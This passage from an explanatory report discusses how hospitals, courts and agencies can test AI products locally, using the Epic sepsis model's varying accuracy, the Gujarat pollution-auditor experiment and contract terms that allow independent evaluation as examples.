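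| Staff | 15 clerks who mainly produce transcripts | One clerk who also runs the front desk | The rural court has to test review with constant interruptions |
| Workflow | Clerks correct drafts the same day | The clerk corrects them once a week | The rural court has to test whether the clerk still catches errors days after the hearing |
| Data | A microphone for each speaker | One microphone on the judge's desk | Neither court can use the other's error rate |
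| Fallback | Other clerks can retype a hearing | Nobody has time to retype one | The rural court needs a stricter pass mark, or a typing service on call |

Hospitals have the best-documented experience of such differences, because hundreds of them adopted the same model for predicting sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

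Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, and it scored 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) give the error rates behind these figures in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Out of 1,000 patients, about 66 had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44, and it flagged about 160 patients who did not have sepsis.

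Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a model can get credit for flagging cases a clinician already suspects. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. A hospital that repeated Epic's test exactly might have confirmed Epic's figure without learning whether the alerts were useful.

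Results also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one network. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across published external tests of the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adapted it first:

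| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate among patients in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The AUROC wouldn't show this because it doesn't depend on the threshold. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than at Oregon or Emory because sepsis is rarer among its patients.

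The last row of the table reflects differences in workflow. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. If these cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 54 per cent of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42 per cent at Michigan. A hospital might therefore improve its results by doing blood counts faster, without changing the model.

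The alerts were live during the study, which may have made the model look better than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched to the new version, so the effect was probably small. A silent trial would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

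Epic's own tests of the second version gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so its figures were not too optimistic this time. The hospitals still needed local tests to choose a threshold and to find out how many false alarms their staff would face.

### How many hospitals test locally

Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's figures for other tools with the average from outside tests. For a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, the figures were almost the same (0.80 and 0.79). For one that predicts death within a year or so, Epic reported 0.89 and outside tests averaged 0.76. That comparison is harsh, since two of the three outside tests covered only cancer patients. The model scored 0.82 in the third, which covered older adults in general. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals at least to run such a model silently before they use it, and to budget for local validation (tests on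 their own patients).

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of US hospitals with predictive AI said in a 2024 survey that they had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models on local data, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. In 2024, 57 per cent said they had done the same for bias.

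Among hospitals that belong to a group, 76 per cent had checked all or most models for accuracy, compared with 41 per cent of independent hospitals. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* gives possible reasons hospitals skip thorough tests, including cost, a lack of technical skills and a belief that the tests aren't required.

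However, the figure for group members may be too favourable. Chang and colleagues asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes even if only a sister hospital had run the test. In the network of nine hospitals, a result from the best site would have badly misled staff at the worst. The survey also relied on hospitals' own reports and didn't cover how large the tests were or whether any model had failed.

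### Who should run the tests

A vendor knows its product best and can test it on data from many customers, but a bad result costs it sales. A deployer can test the product on its own cases with its own staff, but the managers who chose the product may not want to learn that they chose badly. An outside tester can compare products it neither built nor bought, as long as its next contract doesn't depend on pleasing the company whose product it tests.

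Ho and colleagues suggest that agencies could require vendors to hire outside evaluators, and cite an Indian experiment on pollution audits as evidence that independent audits are more truthful. But outside firms conducted every audit in that experiment, and the audits that polluters arranged themselves were unreliable. The experiment is therefore evidence about who should choose, pay and check the auditor.

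Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor. In the study by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 473 factories took part for two years. Chance assigned 233 of them, a figure given by the research funder 3ie, to a new system, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

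- Chance decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- A separate agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. It fell most at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

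Gujarat already had rules against cheating. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate. These rules achieved little while factories could look for a lenient auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than proper measurements would usually have cost, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

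### What carries over to AI

The incentives are similar for AI. A group of courts could pay into a pool, assign testers to products at random, and have someone else re-mark a fifth of the passages. A very low price for a test is also a warning sign. At ten minutes a passage, marking 400 passages takes about 67 hours, so a tester who charges for one day's work can't have marked them all by hand.

AI performance is harder to measure than pollution. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second agency can repeat it. An AI tester can make a product look good without reporting a false number, by choosing easy cases or a generous definition of success. Repeating the test won't expose this, because it will give the same result. Epic's first sepsis figures depended heavily on a definition, though nobody accused the company of cheating. The pool would therefore have to choose the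 cases and the scoring rule as well as the tester.

Gujarat's factories also had a regulator that could punish them, whereas for many AI products only the buyer will act on a bad report. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show which ones a cheaper version could omit. Still, the proposal to make vendors hire their own evaluators looks too much like Gujarat's old system. The agency should choose the evaluator, even if the vendor pays.

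### A prototype for third-party assurance

In accounting, an audit checks a company's records, while assurance also examines how the company produces them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, apply this distinction to AI. Their process has four steps:

1. The assessor finds out who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people the system affects.
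2. The assessor interviews them about every stage, from the reason for using AI to the monitoring after launch, and collects data, code and documents.
3. For each topic, the assessor rates both the process and the outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One topic is how the system fits into existing work. A team that never considered how staff do the task today gets the lowest rating for process.
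4. The assessor gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements.

The grades run from "inadequate access to perform the evaluation" to compliance with best practice. Including the first grade is a good idea because a company that withholds its data receives that grade instead of avoiding a report.

Kim and colleagues tried the process on a document-tagging tool that a large company had already stopped using, and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts after showing them a ten-minute presentation of the process. They report early evidence that the process is usable and finds problems specific to each system. The evidence is thin because they tested their own process and used the first case to develop the ratings.

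In the housing case, Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people, who covered five of the six roles, but nobody who needed housing. They acknowledge that proving effectiveness would take a randomised study over several years.

Even a top grade couldn't replace local tests, because a well-documented sepsis model can still have the wrong threshold for a particular hospital.

### Evaluation laws that rarely reach AI

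US law already requires federal agencies to evaluate their work. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, they must set goals, compare their results with those goals and explain shortfalls. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to list the questions they most need to answer, plan studies to answer them and appoint an evaluation officer.

These plans seldom mention AI. Ho and colleagues found nothing about evaluating it in the latest plans of the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management or the departments of Labor, the Interior, Health and Human Services, Justice and Agriculture. The Department of Veterans Affairs does plan to study how widely people adopt digital health technology, including AI, but high adoption wouldn't show that the technology helps veterans. Agencies may still test AI outside these plans, for instance to comply with M-25-21.

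Agencies can also satisfy the 1993 law with measures that miss the effects of AI. The Social Security Administration's plan sets a target for how quickly the agency processes disability claims and promotes automation to reach it. The plan tracks total overpayments and underpayments, but not the errors made by the automated tools. A tool that worked faster but made more mistakes could help the agency meet its speed target.

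Lack of money and staff is a large part of the problem. The commission behind the Evidence Act recommended letting agencies spend a small share of programme budgets on evaluation, but Congress left this out and told agencies to use existing procedures. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. The Department of Labor's plan for 2023–24 described 26 evaluations in 24 pages, while its 2026 plan has two evaluations in five pages.

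The government has also lost a team that could have helped, the Office of Evaluation Sciences in the General Services Administration. The office designed and ran studies for agencies across the government, completing more than 120 from 2015 onwards. Ho and colleagues report that it no longer exists under the second Trump administration.

### Ways to add capacity

| Remedy | What it provides | Main weakness |
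|---|---|---|
| Shared testing service | One skilled team for many organisations | A single decision can close it |
| Seconded experts | Skills an agency can't hire permanently | They leave, often before the system's next big update |
| Dedicated fund | Money for trials that ordinary budgets can't cover | It runs out, and the funder influences what gets tested |
| Fixed share of programme budgets | Steady money | Small programmes get very little |

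Ho and colleagues support the first three. Their model for a shared service is the closed federal office, which filled key posts with temporary experts. US law lets agencies borrow experts from universities and elsewhere, and these experts could design evaluations, advise on purchases and deal with vendors. Foundations would provide the fund and spend all of it over a limited period. It could support the independent evaluation body modelled on MDRC.

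A shared service couldn't run every test itself. The federal office completed about 12 studies a year, so it would have needed about 37 years to study the 445 high-impact AI uses that agencies listed for 2025. A shared service would be more useful if it wrote test plans, supplied scoring tools and checked samples of the results, while each organisation tested its own cases. It could then run large trials only on the few products that many organisations use.

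Money alone won't help an organisation that has nobody to decide what to test or act on the results. A borrowed expert should therefore work alongside a permanent staff member, who can rerun the tests after the expert leaves.

### What the contract has to allow

A contract can prevent even a buyer with skilled staff from testing a product. Ho and colleagues describe an elite US law school, with experts on AI governance and a standing AI committee, that was about to buy an early licence for a generative AI product. The terms prohibited any "test or review". The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been standard text, in which case other customers may have signed it without noticing.

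US federal agencies have more protection under M-25-22, the 2025 White House memo on buying AI. According to Ho and colleagues, the memo requires contracts to allow continuous monitoring and regular independent evaluation, and requires vendors to provide the necessary access. It also bars contract terms that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tested a product or what the tests found.

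It isn't clear whether "internally" includes an outside evaluator working for the agency. Ho and colleagues argue that it should, and independent evaluation would be difficult if it didn't. The memo doesn't protect law schools or state courts, and a later administration can withdraw it. Ho and colleagues therefore want Congress or the White House budget office to declare no-testing clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects rights or safety.

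Other buyers have to negotiate their own protection. The most important terms are these:

| Term | What the contract should say | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test access | The buyer and its evaluators may test the product before purchase and at any time afterwards, at a price fixed in advance | Otherwise the vendor can refuse a test or make it too expensive |
| Logs | The buyer can export inputs, outputs, dates and version numbers | Staff need them to trace an error and find other affected cases |
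| Notice of changes | The vendor announces changes to the model, instructions and default settings, and keeps the old version available during tests | Quality can fall even when the model stays the same, as it did with Claude Code |
| Right to publish | The buyer may publish its methods and results after the vendor has had time to comment | Other buyers can learn about faults |

Vendors have some fair objections to publication. A badly designed test can damage a good product's reputation, and details of a security flaw can help attackers. A 30-day comment period for the test results and a delay until the vendor has fixed any security flaw would address these objections without giving vendors a veto.

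The right to publish is also the term a buyer is most likely to give up, because most of the benefit goes to others. Buyers that negotiate together have more reason to insist on it, and more influence over the vendor. But the law school's success suggests that even a single customer should ask for it.

### What a small organisation can do

The rural court can't spare staff for a large trial, but its clerk could mark 50 passages from recent hearings in about a day. If 45 are right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A test this size is enough to reject a product that gets 70 per cent right, but not to choose between two that get 88 and 92 per cent right.

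If confidentiality rules allow it, the rural court can get an independent check almost free by exchanging samples with the city court. Each court's staff would mark the other's passages without knowing which product wrote them. The rural court can also ask the vendor for each customer's results instead of an average, and look for those from courts with a single microphone.

Small organisations should be selective about what they use AI for. A court where nobody has time to check live outputs, for example, should keep to uses in which staff notice errors at once and can correct them. It shouldn't buy a system that makes decisions and hope that the vendor will monitor it. For professional health tools, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect developers to track drift and stability, but make the organisations that adopt the tools responsible for the safety of the clinical workflow.

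Small hospitals cannot do some local work. Epic recommends adapting the second version of its sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. A hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need seven years of records, and its patients and treatments may have changed in that time. But if 3 per cent of its visits involve sepsis, it has only about three cases a week, so a nurse could review every one and record whether an alert came in time. After a year, the hospital could estimate the share of cases with timely alerts to within about 8 percentage points.

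### Sharing results between sites

A small organisation will want to rely on other sites' results, but more data from other sites may not help much. The nine networked hospitals that tested Epic's first sepsis model had more than 800,000 patient stays between them. Their average AUROC was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.069 between hospitals. If a tenth hospital resembles the others, a 95 per cent forecast for its result is

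0.65 ± 2.31 × 0.069 × √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 0.65 ± 0.17,

or from 0.48 to 0.82. The model might be useless there or fairly good. More patients at the same nine hospitals would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals.

The tenth hospital can combine the forecast with a small test of its own. Suppose it finds an AUROC of 0.75 from 50 sepsis cases, with a standard error of about 0.04. A standard method weights the local result by

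0.069² / (0.069² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.75,

and gives the remaining quarter of the weight to the other hospitals' average. The combined estimate is about 0.73. Fifty local cases therefore count three times as much as the average from 800,000 stays elsewhere. If the hospitals had been more alike, the average would have deserved more weight.

Sites can safely share test plans, scoring rules, contract terms and fault reports. If one hospital finds that a model fails on a certain image format, any other hospital using the same version can check for the fault in an afternoon. Thresholds, error rates and time savings are much riskier to copy, because they depend on local cases and staff. Before using these figures, an organisation should check that the other site had the same version and settings, similar cases and the same definition of success.

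Institutions can share results without pooling confidential records. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues each analyzed their own patients and combined only the results. They also reported each site separately, showing that the threshold ranged from 14 to 37. An average threshold of 29 would have suited only Oregon.
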